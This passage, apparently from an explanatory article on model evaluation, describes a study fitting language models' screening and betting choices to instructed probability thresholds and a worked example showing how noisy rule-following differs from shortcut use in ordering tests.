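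The prompts stated thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% in three ways. For the 10% threshold, one prompt named the percentage. Another said that missing a case of the disease was nine times as costly as an unnecessary screening. A third offered a bet that gained 9 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. In general, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking, on average, when the probability is above

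t = 1 / (r + 1)

If a patient has a 15% chance of having the disease, the average result of the bet is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1 = 0.5 points, so a model that aims for the highest average should accept. With a gain of only 4 points, the threshold is 20% and the average result is −0.25, so it should decline.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all of its responses to a case. They then fitted

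ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model chooses to act. The inferred threshold is the value of z at which P is one half. The slope β measures how sharply the model's choices change around that point. For example, two models could both have an inferred threshold of 10%. If one has a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 10, they will screen a patient with a 15% chance of disease 61% and 99% of the time. The first model applies the same rule much less reliably.

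Smolin and Wilder compared three models in detail. The thresholds inferred for the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, were closest to the instructed ones. Those for the weaker models were further off and varied across the three wordings, even though all three called for the same decisions. They were often higher for bets, which Smolin and Wilder point out could reflect risk aversion rather than a mistake. Still, a threshold inferred from one wording would not have predicted the weaker models' choices under another.

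The strongest model's results are good evidence that the stated threshold influenced its choices, but they don't show that it first worked out a probability and then compared it with the threshold. Smolin and Wilder caution that models may not follow those two steps when they respond, though the more capable models came closer to behaving as if they did.

The written reasoning also affected the models' beliefs. In a separate experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case. A model could therefore screen a patient on one try and not on the next while applying the threshold correctly both times, because its reasoning led to estimates on different sides of the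 threshold.

### Three explanations for a high score

A model that does well on an ordering test might be applying the rule perfectly, applying it with occasional errors, or using a mix of shortcuts. These explanations make different predictions even when the average scores are the same.

Suppose a test asks which of two people is taller, for 100 pairs of people. It asks about each pair in four versions, two that name the taller person first and two that name the taller person second. A noisy rule follower gets each question right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. Another model never uses transitivity. It recognizes the people at the ends of the order, which settles 80 of the pairs, and chooses the first name for the other 20. The predictions are:

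| | Exact rule | Noisy rule | Mixture of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the taller person comes first | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy when the taller person comes second | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Pairs with all four versions right | 100% | 66% | 80% |
| Average accuracy after a majority vote over three tries | 100% | 97% | 90% |

A model that follows a rule but makes random errors is less consistent than one that uses shortcuts, because its errors occur on different questions each time, while shortcuts fail on the same ones. A low consistency score is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts. It is more useful to test whether the errors depend on an irrelevant detail, such as who is named first, and whether taking a vote across repeated answers removes them.

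*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some of their answers must have changed, because there would be no gap if the models had failed on the same questions every time. The combined figure doesn't show whether the answers changed at random or because of the new wording. Random errors alone could produce a gap this large, since an independent 3% chance of error on each try would lower the score to about 86% over five tries. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so much of the gap probably has little to do with applying rules.

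Researchers can test whether a model's inconsistent answers come from noise in applying a rule or from shortcuts by comparing its answers to one question asked repeatedly with its answers to several variants asked once each. A noisy rule follower should change its answer about equally often in both cases, while a model that uses shortcuts should change its answer more often between variants, and in a predictable direction.

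Real models may also combine the rule with shortcuts, as people do and as GPT-4 seemed to when it decoded shift ciphers. In the example above, the most informative questions are about the 20 pairs that don't include anyone at the ends of the order. When the taller person is named second, the noisy rule follower gets 90% of these questions right and the model with shortcuts gets none. These are only 40 of the 400 questions, so they barely affect the average. A model that applied the rule to half of these pairs and chose the first name for the rest would score 50% on them, about the same as a model that guessed. When the taller person is named first, it would score 100% on the same pairs, while the model that guessed would still score about 50%.
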